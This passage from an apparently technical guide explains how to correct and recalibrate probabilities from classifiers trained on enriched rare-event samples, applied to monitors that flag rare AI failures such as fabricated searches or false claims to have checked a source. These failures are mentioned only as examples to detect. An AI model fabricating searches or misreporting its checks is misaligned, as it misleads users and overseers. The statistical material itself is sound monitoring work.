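In their data on wars, π is 1,042/303,814, or 0.34%, so (1 − π)/π is 290.6. In a balanced sample ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1, and the correction is ln 290.6, or 5.67. If a model fitted to the balanced sample predicts even odds of war for a pair of countries (log-odds of 0), the corrected log-odds are −5.67 and the probability is 0.34%. A sample with two peaceful pairs for every war needs a correction of 4.98, and one with five per war needs 4.06.

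According to King and Zeng, epidemiologists usually credit this result to a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke. Econometricians credit a 1977 paper by Manski and Lerman, who in turn credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

The correction requires a value for π, the true rate of the rare event. King and Zeng could take theirs from a complete list of wars, but a developer usually has only an estimate. If she assumes 0.1% and the true rate is 0.2%, her intercept will be too low by ln 2, or about 0.69, and every small probability will come out at about half its true value. This error does not affect the slopes or the ranking of conversations.

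The result also depends on the logistic form. A probit model, for example, uses a different curve to turn the weighted sum into a probability, so enrichment changes more than the intercept. The odds formula still corrects the model's outputs.

### Prior correction or weighting

King and Zeng's second correction, which they attribute to Manski and Lerman, changes how the model is fitted. Logistic regression chooses the coefficients that maximize the log-likelihood, a sum with one term for each case. The weighted version multiplies each term by the class weight defined earlier. In a balanced sample of the war data, the weights are 0.007 for wars and 1.993 for peaceful pairs, so one peaceful pair counts as much as 291 wars.

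If the model is well specified, weighting wastes information. It gives very little weight to the failures, which carry the most information per case, and a few non-failures that look like failures can dominate the fit. King and Zeng, citing the statisticians Scott and Wild, say that weighting is slightly less precise than prior correction in large samples. They also prove that, for logistic regression, more elaborate econometric estimators reduce to prior correction when the researcher does not know the sampling probability in advance. The usual standard errors are badly wrong for a weighted fit, so the analyst needs White's robust standard errors, whereas prior correction works with the ordinary ones.

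Weighting does better when the model is wrong. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented example about oatmeal and a rare disease. A tenth of the population has a family history of the disease, and half eats oatmeal, independently of family history. Oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 20 for people with a family history and divides them by about 150 for everyone else. A logistic regression with one term for oatmeal and one for family history cannot represent this, because it gives oatmeal a single odds ratio. In the whole population, the best-fitting odds ratio is 4.0, so oatmeal looks harmful. In a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, it is 0.44, so oatmeal looks protective. Prior correction changes only the intercept, so it cannot correct the odds ratio.

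The reversal happens because logistic regression fits some regions more closely than others. A given change in log-odds moves a probability near 50% much more than one near 0%, so the fit concentrates on people whose probabilities are closest to 50%. In the whole population, those are the people with a family history. Balancing the classes raises everyone's odds, which moves the much larger group without a family history closer to 50% and gives them more influence on the fit. Weights undo this, and with enough data the weighted fit returns to 4.0.

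Neither 4.0 nor 0.44 is correct for anyone in the example. Adding a third term for people who both eat oatmeal and have a family history would make the model correct, and the two methods would then agree. But Fithian and Hastie doubt that anyone can add every missing term in practice, since 1,000 features already produce 500,500 quadratic terms. A monitor for AI failures runs the same risk if, for example, long replies indicate a higher chance of failure in coding conversations and a lower chance elsewhere.

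King and Zeng recommend prior correction to researchers who are confident in their model and its variables, and weighting to everyone else. That advice fits large samples better than small ones, as two simulations by Fithian and Hastie illustrate. In the first, the model was wrong. The data had five features, 1% of observations were positive, and each method used about 2,000 observations. In the second, the model was right, the data had 50 features, 10% of observations were positive, and each method used about 20,000. Both methods sampled the classes equally, and Fithian and Hastie ran each simulation 1,000 times.

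| Simulation | Method | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | Prior correction | 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.19 |
| Wrong model | Weighting | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Right model | Prior correction | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Right model | Weighting | 0.59 | 1.7 | 2.29 |

With the wrong model, weighting removed most of the bias of prior correction but nearly quadrupled the variance, so the total error was about the same. A larger sample would have favored weighting, because variance shrinks with more data and the bias of prior correction does not. With the right model, weighting had about two and a half times the total error of prior correction. It also had more bias, although the bias of both methods approaches zero as the sample grows.

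### How many non-failures to keep

A developer who has all the failures still has to decide how many non-failures to add. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, analyzes a dataset that keeps growing while the share of failures in it shrinks towards zero. He proves that the error of the coefficients then falls with the square root of the number of failures, however large the whole dataset is. His simulations had one feature with a true slope of 1, and he repeated each one 1,000 times:

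| Cases in the dataset | Expected failures | Mean squared error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.007 |

The largest dataset had 1,000 times as many cases as the smallest but only eight times as many failures, and its error was about one-ninth as large.

It follows that most non-failures can be dropped, but Wang proves that this adds no error in the limit only if the remaining non-failures still far outnumber the failures. If the two numbers are similar, the error still shrinks at the same rate as with the full data as failures accumulate, but it stays larger.

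Wang tested this on simulated datasets of 100,000 cases with about 400 failures each. He kept all the failures and between 0.5% and 100% of the non-failures. At 0.5%, which left roughly as many non-failures as failures, the loss of precision was significant. Above 10%, or about 25 non-failures per failure, the estimates were almost as good as with the full data.

He also compared the two corrections. The unweighted fit with a corrected intercept was more precise than the weighted fit when few non-failures remained, and he proves that in large samples it is never less precise, provided the model is right. The text of the paper does not give the errors as numbers, but his variance formulas do. For this design at 0.5%, they imply a mean squared error about twice that of the full data for the unweighted fit and about three times for the weighted one. (Duplicating failures, by contrast, can lose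 precision.)

As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng recommend fewer non-failures, no more than two to five for each failure when non-failures cost money to collect. They suggest starting with all the failures and an equal number of non-failures, then adding more non-failures until the confidence intervals are narrow enough. For a feature that has little to do with failure, five non-failures per failure are enough, since they bring the variance to within 20% of its minimum. A strongly predictive feature requires more, because the informative non-failures resemble failures, and a small random sample contains few of them.

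Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, extend the theory to models in which a neural network replaces the weighted sum. The theory assumes that failure remains unlikely whatever the features, and they explain that it may not apply otherwise. Phoning while driving fits the assumption because crashes remain rare even though the risk is higher. Covid infection does not fit because it was rare in the population but likely for someone whose family member at home had tested positive. Some AI failures are like Covid infection in this respect. If a certain jailbreak prompt works half the time, failures are rare overall but common among conversations that contain it, and the result that only the number of failures matters may not hold.

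### Local case-control sampling

Fithian and Hastie's own method looks for the informative non-failures instead of drawing them at random. It starts from a pilot model, a rough first guess at the probability of failure for each case, and has three steps:

1. Keep each case with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it: one minus the pilot's probability for a failure, and the pilot's probability itself for a non-failure.
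2. Fit a logistic regression to the cases that remain.
3. Add the pilot's coefficients to the fitted ones.

If a conversation is a non-failure and the pilot assigned it a 0.1% chance of failure, it has a 0.1% chance of staying in the sample. A non-failure assigned a 40% chance of failure has a 40% chance of staying. Almost all failures to which the pilot assigned a low probability stay.

The third step generalizes the intercept correction. If the pilot assigns a case probability q, the ratio of the two sampling rates, a₁/a₀, is (1 − q)/q, and its logarithm is the negative of the pilot's log-odds. The log-odds in the sample are therefore the true log-odds minus the pilot's, and adding the pilot's back gives the true log-odds. Selection here depends on both the label and the features, as it did when a developer kept only confirmed flags, but it can be corrected because the sampling rate of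 every case is known.

The method is efficient because, with an accurate pilot, each label in the sample is about equally likely to be 0 or 1 given its features, and such cases add the most precision. Fithian and Hastie prove that, if the model is right and the pilot is accurate and comes from separate data, the variance is exactly twice that of a fit to the full dataset, however small the sample. Multiplying all the sampling probabilities by 5 (and weighting the cases whose result exceeds 1) makes the sample about three times as large and brings the variance to within 20% of the full-data value.

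In the two simulations above, local case-control sampling had a total error of 0.03 when the model was wrong, compared with 0.18 and 0.19 for the other methods. When the model was right, its error was 0.04, compared with 0.93 and 2.29. The comparison was fair in that the cases used for the pilot counted towards the method's sample size. Fithian and Hastie also tried local sampling on 350,000 web pages, about 60% of them spam. The classes were nearly balanced, but most pages were easy to classify, so the method kept only about 10% of them. In theory, local sampling should have about twice the full-data variance and ordinary case-control sampling about five times. The observed variances were close to these predictions but somewhat higher.

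When the model is wrong, the method converges to the full-population fit only if the pilot also converges to it. Fithian and Hastie therefore recommend a weighted case-control fit as the pilot when no earlier model is available.

For AI developers, the main limitation is that the first step uses the label of every case. The method reduces computing time but not the amount of labelling, so it suits a developer whose automated grader has already labelled a million conversations. If human labels are the expensive part, the developer can instead sample conversations by the pilot's score before labelling them. Selection is then based on a feature, and a well-specified model that includes that feature among its inputs needs no correction.

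Later work has varied which cases to keep. *Surprise sampling* (2020) aims to improve the method and extend it to other kinds of data. Wang and colleagues keep every failure and sample only non-failures, using higher rates where a pilot estimate of the chance of failure is higher. They compare two corrections for these rates. The first weights each non-failure by the inverse of its sampling rate, and the second adds the negative logarithm of the rate to the model's log-odds during fitting. If a non-failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, the first gives it a weight of 10,000, enough to dominate the fit, while the second adds 9.2 to its log-odds.

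Wang and colleagues tested both methods on more than 0.3 trillion advertising records, with about one click for every 80 non-clicks. The second method was better at ranking clicks above non-clicks, by a small margin when the sample kept 1% to 5% of the original data and by a clear margin when it kept less than 1%. They measured only the AUC, so the experiment did not test whether the corrected probabilities were calibrated.

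### Small-sample bias

Even in a random sample with no enrichment, logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of a rare outcome when the sample contains few examples of it. King and Zeng explain this bias with a single feature that tends to be higher for failures. A sample with thousands of non-failures and five failures gives a good estimate of the feature's highest value among non-failures, but a much worse estimate of its lowest value among failures, because the lowest of five draws is almost always above the lowest value in the population. The model therefore places the boundary between the classes too far towards the failures.

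For a simple model with the slope fixed at 1, King and Zeng give a rough approximation for the bias of the intercept:

(p − 0.5) / (n p(1 − p)),

where n is the sample size and p is the average probability of failure. When p is small, this is about −1 divided by twice the number of failures. With 20 failures the bias is about −0.025, whether the sample has 1,000 cases or 100,000, in line with Allison's point that the number of events matters and not their percentage.

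King and Zeng simulated data with one feature and measured the difference, in percentage points, between the relative risks estimated by ordinary logistic regression and by their corrected version. The true relative risk was about 7, or 700%.

| Share of failures | Sample size | Expected failures | Gap between the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 500 | 5 or 6 | 332 |
| 1.1% | 1,000 | 11 | 173 |
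| 2.8% | 500 | 14 | 128 |
| 1.1% | 2,000 | 22 | 78 |
| 2.8% | 1,000 | 28 | 63 |
| 0.15% | 20,000 | 30 | 54 |
| 2.8% | 2,000 | 56 | 28 |

The gap shrinks steadily as the number of failures grows. It is only slightly smaller in a sample of 20,000 with 30 failures than in a sample of 1,000 with 28.

Their correction has two parts. The first estimates the bias of each coefficient from the fitted model and subtracts it, which also reduces the variance. The second allows for uncertainty in the coefficients when computing a probability. Suppose the estimated log-odds of a failure are −6.9 (a probability of 0.1%), but the true value is equally likely to be one unit higher or one unit lower. The two probabilities are then 0.27% and 0.04%, and their average is about 0.15%. Ignoring the uncertainty would give 0.1%, which is about a third too low.

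The second part lowers the mean squared error of individual probabilities but makes them too high on average, so adding them up tends to overestimate the total number of failures.

A more widely available alternative is penalized likelihood, which David Firth introduced in 1993. It adds a penalty to the log-likelihood that pulls the estimates away from extreme values. In a model with only an intercept, this is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a non-failure to the data, so 2 failures in 2,000 conversations give an estimate of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. King and Zeng found that Firth's method and theirs almost always agreed to within half a percent.

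Firth's method also works when a feature separates the classes perfectly. If every failure in a dataset contains a false claim to have checked a source and no other case does, the ordinary estimate of the slope is infinite, while Firth's is finite. Allison sees a case for always using it, since it takes almost no extra computing time. He warns that it is less trustworthy for p-values and confidence intervals, and it cannot give useful estimates from a dataset with almost no failures. Allison answered that "sometimes you just have to give up" when a reader asked about a sample of 214 with two events.

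Enrichment does not remove the small-sample bias and can make it worse. King and Zeng simulated samples of 1,000 with 2.8% events and discarded up to 90% of the non-events. The ordinary estimates became more biased as they discarded more, while their corrected estimates stayed close to the truth with both prior correction and weighting. A developer with 30 failures should therefore apply a small-sample correction to the enriched data and then adjust the intercept. With the running example's 1,000 failures, she can skip the small-sample correction, because the approximate intercept bias in a random sample is only −0.0005. The shift of 6.91 from enrichment stays the same however many failures she collects.

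## Adjusting a trained model's probabilities to deployment prevalence

Subtracting a constant from the intercept corrects a logistic regression fitted to an enriched sample. The same idea works on the outputs of any classifier that produces probabilities, such as a neural network, without changing the trained model. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule and point out the drawback of retraining the classifier every time the class shares change.

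### The formula for two classes

Let p be the failure probability that a model trained on the enriched sample assigns to a conversation. The corrected probability is

(p × π/ρ) / [p × π/ρ + (1 − p) × (1 − π)/(1 − ρ)].

The two ratios are the class weights from the running example, 0.002 for failures and 1.998 for non-failures. For an output of 0.9, the numerator is 0.0018 and the denominator is 0.0018 + 0.1998, so the corrected probability is 0.89%. Dividing the odds by 999 gives the same answer:

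| Model output | Odds | Odds divided by 999 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.009 | 0.89% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.099 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 10.0 | 90.9% |

Outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to deployment probabilities of 9% and 50%. A tool that rounds its scores to two decimals prints 1.00 for everything above 0.995, which covers corrected probabilities from 17% to 100%. A developer who plans to correct the scores later should therefore store the log-odds.

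Liu credits the formula to a 2001 paper by Elkan and a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. In 2015, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived a version for undersampling, where the developer keeps every failure and a random share β of the non-failures:

βp / (βp + 1 − p).

With β = 1/999 and p = 0.9, this is again 0.89%. The undersampling version uses β, which the developer chose, instead of π. It gives probabilities at the prevalence of the pool she sampled from, so if failures have since become twice as common, she needs the general formula with the new π.

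### More than two classes

If a monitor distinguishes several kinds of failure, the correction multiplies each class's output by that class's deployment share divided by its sample share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Saerens and colleagues used this correction as one step of an algorithm that also estimates unknown deployment shares. Suppose an enriched sample is half non-failures, a quarter harassment and a quarter fabricated searches, and the model gives one conversation the outputs below.

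| | Deployment share | Sample share | Ratio | Output | Output × ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-failure | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0.10 | 0.1998 | 99.28% |
| Harassment | 0.08% | 25% | 0.0032 | 0.30 | 0.00096 | 0.48% |
| Fabricated search | 0.02% | 25% | 0.0008 | 0.60 | 0.00048 | 0.24% |

The raw outputs make a fabricated search twice as likely as harassment. After correction, harassment is twice as likely as a fabricated search, because it is four times as common in deployment, which the sample did not reflect. The correction never changes the ranking of conversations when there are only two classes, but with three or more it can change which conversation has the higher total probability of failure. It can therefore matter even to a developer who only wants a ranking.

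### Moving the threshold instead

Because the two-class correction preserves order, every cutoff on the corrected probability has an equivalent cutoff on the raw output. Suppose missing a failure is 99 times as bad as reviewing a harmless conversation. Flagging is then worthwhile when the corrected probability is above 1%, or odds of 1/99. The equivalent raw odds are 999/99, or about 10.1, which gives a raw cutoff of 0.91. A developer will flag the same conversations whether she corrects every score and flags those above 1% or leaves the scores alone and flags those above 0.91.

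A raw output of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.1% probability of failure in deployment, so a cutoff of 0.5 makes sense only if a missed failure is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers who leave the cutoff at 0.5 may not notice that they are making this judgment.

A developer needs the corrected probabilities when a fixed cutoff is not enough. If a missed failure does more harm in a medical conversation than in a chat about films, the two need different cutoffs, and the developer can only set them sensibly using probabilities that are accurate in deployment. Corrected probabilities can also be summed to estimate the number of failures. A queue of 200 conversations with an average corrected probability of 5% should contain about 10 failures, whereas summing the raw outputs would give nearly 200.

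### When the correction gives wrong answers

Prior correction assumes prior shift, meaning that class prevalence differs between the sample and deployment but the distribution of cases within each class does not. It also requires a model that is well calibrated on the enriched data.

A small calibration error on the enriched data can become a serious one after the correction. Suppose that 90% of the held-out enriched conversations with an output of 0.99 are failures, so the model is overconfident by nine percentage points. The correction turns 0.99 into 9.0%, but the right answer for these conversations is 0.89%, so the corrected probability is ten times too high. The formula divides the odds by 999 whether or not they were right, which leaves an error of about eight percentage points on a probability that should be below 1%.

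Overconfidence of this kind is common. Sipka and colleagues attribute it, in neural networks for images, to overfitting the training set. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, warn that adapting uncalibrated outputs to new class shares can even lower accuracy. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a public set of small photographs in 100 classes, it did help, but calibration made it help much more. Under the most extreme change of class shares, adapting the raw outputs raised accuracy by a median of about 14 percentage points, and calibrating them first raised it by 24 to 25. (They estimated the new shares from unlabelled photographs, so these gains also depend on how good those estimates were.)

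The prior shift assumption failed for one fine-tuned safety classifier. In *Baszta* (2026), Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski trained a Polish language model with 124 million parameters to detect five categories of harmful text, including requests for help with crime. Most of the training texts were statements, but the team then tested the model on Gadzi Język, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts phrased as instructions. An early version of the classifier gave criminal texts an average crime probability of 0.83 on its validation data and 0.19 on the benchmark.

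Under prior shift those two averages would agree, apart from sampling error, because both cover only texts that belong to the crime category. The criminal texts themselves had changed, so no adjustment for class shares could be right. Learning a correction from the validation data did not work either. The benchmark score was 0.178 with the raw outputs and about 0.22 after the team tried two standard recalibration methods, compared with 0.603 when they picked the cutoffs on the benchmark itself. (The score is macro F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each category and averages over the five. Picking cutoffs on the test data makes 0.603 optimistic.)

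### Recalibrating on held-out data

Recalibration fits a mapping from the model's scores to probabilities, using labelled cases that the model did not train on. It can correct the effect of enrichment and the model's own miscalibration at the same time. Three methods are common.

- Platt scaling fits a logistic regression whose only feature is the model's log-odds z, so the new log-odds are az + b.
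- Isotonic regression sorts the cases by score and fits the step function that matches the labels best without ever decreasing.
- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T.

Prior correction is Platt scaling with a fixed at 1 and b fixed at −ln 999, or −6.91, instead of fitted to data.

Temperature scaling alone cannot undo enrichment, because it divides the log-odds by a positive number T, whereas the correction requires adding a constant to all of them. An output of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so it stays at 0.5 for any T when it should become 0.1%. An output of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, which should become −4.7, but dividing by a positive T cannot change the sign.

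Temperature scaling might still seem adequate for calibrating the model on enriched data, with prior correction afterwards. Alexandari and colleagues found that it often left a systematic bias. On held-out photographs from CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the average probability for a class did not match the share of photographs in that class, although the class shares had not changed. Their remedy, bias-corrected temperature scaling, adds a constant for each class:

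probability of class i ∝ exp(zᵢ/T + bᵢ),

where zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i. With two classes this is Platt scaling.

They tested the remedy on retinal photographs, 73% of which showed healthy eyes, by changing that share in the test set. They used 1,500 labelled images for calibration.

| Calibration before adapting | Accuracy gain, 50% healthy | Accuracy gain, 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|
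| None | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Temperature only | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Temperature and a bias for each class | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |

The bias terms made less difference on CIFAR-100, where under the most extreme shift both versions gained about 24 points.

Alexandari and colleagues also changed the denominator of the ratio from each class's share of the labels to the model's average output for that class on held-out data. The two are equal if the model is unbiased, but if it is biased, using the label shares makes the algorithm estimate a change in prevalence where none has happened.

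### How many failures recalibration needs

A random sample of deployment traffic is the most direct source of data for recalibration because it requires no assumption about how the enriched sample arose. But it contains very few failures: at a prevalence of 0.1%, a developer who labels 10,000 random conversations should expect ten failures.

Ten failures are enough to roughly estimate a single correction to the model's log-odds. The developer can keep the model's slope and shift all the log-odds by the same amount until the predicted probabilities add up to the number of failures she found. The standard error of that shift is about 1/√10, or 0.32, so the corrected probabilities could easily be off by nearly a factor of two in either direction. With the two failures that 2,000 conversations provide, they could be off by a factor of four.

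Isotonic regression works less well with so few failures. It assigns a probability of zero to every conversation that scores below the lowest-scoring failure, and if the highest-scoring conversation is a failure, it assigns that conversation a probability of 100%.

Liu's experiments with tree ensembles fit this pattern, although he recalibrated models trained on SMOTE data rather than on a case-control sample. Platt scaling gave a lower calibration error than isotonic regression on the four datasets with 34 to 1,586 rare cases. Isotonic regression did better on the fifth, which had 1,915.

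#### Using an enriched calibration set

The developer can get more failures by holding out part of the enriched sample. In the running example she might train on 500 failures and 500 non-failures and recalibrate on the rest. There are two ways to reach the deployment scale:

1. Fit the recalibration with the class weights of 0.002 and 1.998, so that its output is already a deployment probability.
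2. Fit it without weights, so that it describes the enriched sample, and then apply prior correction.

For isotonic regression, the two methods give identical results because each step is the share of failures among the cases in it, as in the checked-source example. For Platt scaling they differ, and the trade-off is the same as between weighting and prior correction in a logistic regression.

Both still require random selection within each class and a value for π. They also cannot reliably distinguish between high probabilities. A conversation with a 50% chance of failure in deployment has failure odds of 999 to 1 in the enriched sample, so held-out cases with such scores should include one non-failure for every 999 failures. The developer has only 500 failures in total, so she will probably see no non-failures among those cases, and the data will look much the same whether the true probability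 is 50% or 95%.

Adding non-failures to the calibration set fixes this. With 50,500 instead of 500, the correction factor drops from 999 to about 10, and a conversation with a 50% chance of failure falls in a group with about ten failures per non-failure. An automated grader could label the extra conversations, as long as reviewers check the high-scoring ones, where a few wrong labels would change the result most.

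#### Calibration data without safe text

Górski and colleagues also report a case where the calibration set had almost no negatives. Of the 520 prompts in Gadzi Język, 505 (97%) involve crime, and none is harmless. The team used 172 of the prompts to fit a temperature and a cutoff for each category that maximized F1. For crime, this gave a temperature of 4.3 and a cutoff of 0.025. A typical harmless text had log-odds of about −3.3 for crime, and dividing by 4.3 raised its probability to roughly 0.3, far above the cutoff. The classifier then flagged every harmless text as crime.

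The team refitted the same model on half of a set of 4,522 texts, 1,741 of them harmless. The refitted model flagged 5.5% of the harmless texts in the other half, but its score on the full benchmark fell from 0.700 to 0.496. About 5% of the distinct texts in the larger set had also been in the training data, so the 5.5% may be slightly too low. Class weights could not have fixed the first fit, because harmless text had no chance of entering the benchmark.

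The report also credits temperature scaling with raising the benchmark score from 0.603, with chosen cutoffs alone, to 0.699. Scaling can't have improved discrimination, because each category has its own yes-or-no output. Dividing its log-odds by T leaves the order of the texts unchanged, and any cutoff on the scaled output has an equivalent on the raw one. The gain more likely comes from the search for cutoffs. The team's listed cutoffs are all multiples of 0.025, a grid too coarse to separate very low probabilities, and a temperature above 1 spreads those probabilities out.

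#### Checking the result when failures are rare

Recalibrated models are usually checked with a reliability diagram, which groups predictions into bins and plots the average prediction in each bin against the observed frequency. In *Calibrate*, Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) show a model that looks well calibrated when each bin holds the same number of predictions but poorly calibrated when each bin covers the same range of probabilities. They also note that a few crowded bins can dominate the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

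This problem is extreme when failures are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, nearly every corrected probability is below 10% and falls into the first of ten equal-width bins. A model that gives every conversation a 1% chance of failure overestimates the risk tenfold, yet its expected calibration error is only 0.009. A model that always predicts zero scores 0.001. In Liu's most imbalanced dataset, 1.4% of cases were positive, so always predicting zero would score 0.014, not far from the 0.008 of the models he trained without resampling. Errors that are hard to see in the average gap show up in the ratio of predicted to observed failures, calculated in bins that each contain a reasonable number of failures.

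### What resampling does to probabilities

Much of the evidence on this comes from medicine, where a wrong probability can lead to a wrong treatment. In addition to the simulations described earlier, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used data for diagnosing ovarian cancer in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They tested random undersampling, random oversampling (duplicating rare cases) and SMOTE with ordinary and penalized logistic regression, and all three methods again led to overestimated risks.

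In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested the same methods on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with eight types of model. They asked researchers who had published risk models to retrain those models on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, changing nothing else. They scored the models on held-out patients with the original mix.

AUC typically changed very little, by −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

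The study also lists calibration intercepts, which measure how far the log-odds are off on average. Zero is ideal and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk. If a model absorbs the new class mix completely, Bayes' rule predicts the intercept: it should be the log-odds of the outcome in the original data. Andersen and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their figures allow it:

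| Task and model | Share with outcome | Predicted intercept | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Raised ketones, TabPFN (a pretrained network for tables) | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.31 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
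| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The undersampled models are off by almost exactly the amount that prior correction would subtract, so subtracting this known constant would remove most of the harm from undersampling in these rows. An exception is a dataset on weekly low blood sugar, where the formula predicts −2.24 but the undersampled boosted trees had −1.02.

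One comparison in the study looks unreliable. For cardiovascular death, which affected about 3% of patients, the logistic regression trained on the original data had an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, whereas always predicting zero would have scored about 0.03. The logistic regression was probably already trained with some other form of class balancing.

Oversampling and SMOTE also match the prediction for logistic regression, but their results for more flexible models vary. Oversampled boosted trees came close to it for undiagnosed diabetes and fell far short of it for deaths in intensive care. Boosted trees for survival in sepsis, which used only age, sex and the number of sepsis episodes, matched it under both methods. A likely reason for the shortfalls is that a deep tree with enough features can isolate each rare case in its own small region. Duplicating a case there changes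 little, because the region already consisted of rare cases, and the model's probabilities elsewhere hardly move. Subtracting the full constant would overcorrect such a model. A developer who has duplicated rare cases or added synthetic ones should therefore measure the shift on held-out data instead of calculating it from the class shares.

### Why the formula fails for SMOTE

SMOTE picks a real rare case and one of its nearest rare neighbours, and places an artificial case at a random point on the line between them. Suppose one failure occurred in a conversation with 10 turns and no web searches, and another in a conversation with 50 turns and eight searches. SMOTE might create a failure with 30 turns and four searches, even if real failures never look like that. Andersen and colleagues add that averaging categories or laboratory values in this way can produce impossible patients.

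Liu tested prior correction on boosted trees trained with SMOTE, averaged over his five datasets.

| | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE, uncorrected | 0.090 | 0.863 |
| SMOTE with prior correction | 0.096 | 0.863 |
| SMOTE with isotonic regression | 0.026 | 0.835 |

On one dataset, a census sample in which 24% of people were positive, prior correction more than doubled the error, from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu offers the intuitive hypothesis that SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like, which violates the prior shift assumption. The intercepts above suggest a second cause, since the predictions of boosted trees often shifted only partway toward the new class mix after SMOTE, while the formula corrects for the full shift. Boosted trees were also poorly calibrated before any resampling (0.082), which violates the other condition. Liu did not test the formula on undersampled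 data and cites Dal Pozzolo and colleagues for the claim that it works there.

Recalibrating the SMOTE models with Platt scaling cut their error from 0.061 to 0.021, averaged over boosted trees and random forests. Models trained without resampling had an error of 0.052, but Liu lists no recalibrated version of them, so the SMOTE models' advantage may be due entirely to Platt scaling. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), which *Tipping the Balance* cites, standard recalibration did not fully remove the miscalibration that resampling caused.

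### When only the ranking matters

Some uses of a monitor need only a ranking, not probabilities. If reviewers can read 200 conversations a day, they need the 200 with the highest scores, whether the top score is 0.999 or 0.5. Resampling can be worth trying in these cases, and Liu's results for tree ensembles provide some support. Average AUC was 0.850 without resampling, 0.867 with SMOTE, 0.863 with oversampling and 0.861 with class weights, and only undersampling lowered it.

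After Platt scaling, the AUC of the SMOTE models fell from 0.867 to 0.848, partly because Liu had to set aside 30% of the training data to fit the scaling. Liu calls the drop negligible because 0.848 is close to the 0.850 obtained without resampling, but the drop erased SMOTE's entire gain.

In Andersen and colleagues' study, undersampling clearly improved the AUC in one task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. The AUC of a random forest rose from 0.88 to 0.91. However, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the highest-ranked cases, fell from 0.22 to 0.19, which is probably a loss for a team that reviews only the highest scores. In another task, predicting undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE lowered the AUC of an automated ensemble from 0.84 to 0.73.

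A more dependable advantage of undersampling is that it leaves fewer cases to label and train on. A developer who undersamples for that reason can keep the raw scores as long as one model ranks all the conversations. If she merges the queues of two monitors trained on samples with different shares of failures, she has to correct both sets of scores first. A raw score of 0.9 from a monitor trained on 50% failures corresponds to a 0.89% probability of failure in deployment, while the same score from one trained on 10% failures corresponds to 7.5%.

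## Why importance weights lose their effect in networks trained to convergence

Prior correction and recalibration adjust a model's probabilities after training. Class weights are meant to make the same correction during training, which they do in logistic regression but may not do in large neural networks. Suppose a developer trains a network on the enriched sample with weights of 0.002 for failures and 1.998 for non-failures. If she keeps training until the network fits every example, the classifier may be almost the same as one trained without weights.

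### Weights act only where a model makes errors

In the enriched sample, 90 failures and 10 non-failures claim to have checked a source. A model that sees only whether the claim is present must give all 100 conversations the same probability of failure, so it cannot be right about all of them. The class weights change the best single probability from 90% to 0.89%.

Now suppose the model reads the full text and can tell the 100 conversations apart. It can give the 90 failures probabilities near 100% and the 10 non-failures probabilities near 0%. The loss on every case is then close to zero, and it stays close to zero whether it is multiplied by 0.002 or 1.998. The model no longer has to fit some cases worse to fit others better, so there is no tradeoff for the weights to change. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) credits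 a general version of this argument to Wen, Yu and Greiner, who showed for a broad family of loss functions that a model with zero loss on the unweighted data also minimizes the weighted loss.

Shimodaira had shown a related limit in 2000. Under covariate shift, the ordinary unweighted fit is the best one in large samples if the model can represent the true relation. Weights help when it cannot. Byrd and Lipton give the example of a straight line fitted to a curve. The line has to miss some points, and the weights determine which ones.

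Under prior shift, weights matter even if the model is well specified, because the classes may overlap, so that the same input can be a failure or a non-failure. The right probability for such an input depends on how common failures are. But an overparameterized network has enough capacity to fit every training label, even when the classes overlap. Fitting every training example is called interpolation.

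### Separable data and the maximum margin

A network can interpolate the same data in many ways, and importance weights might still influence which solution training reaches. The clearest theory on this question is for linear models.

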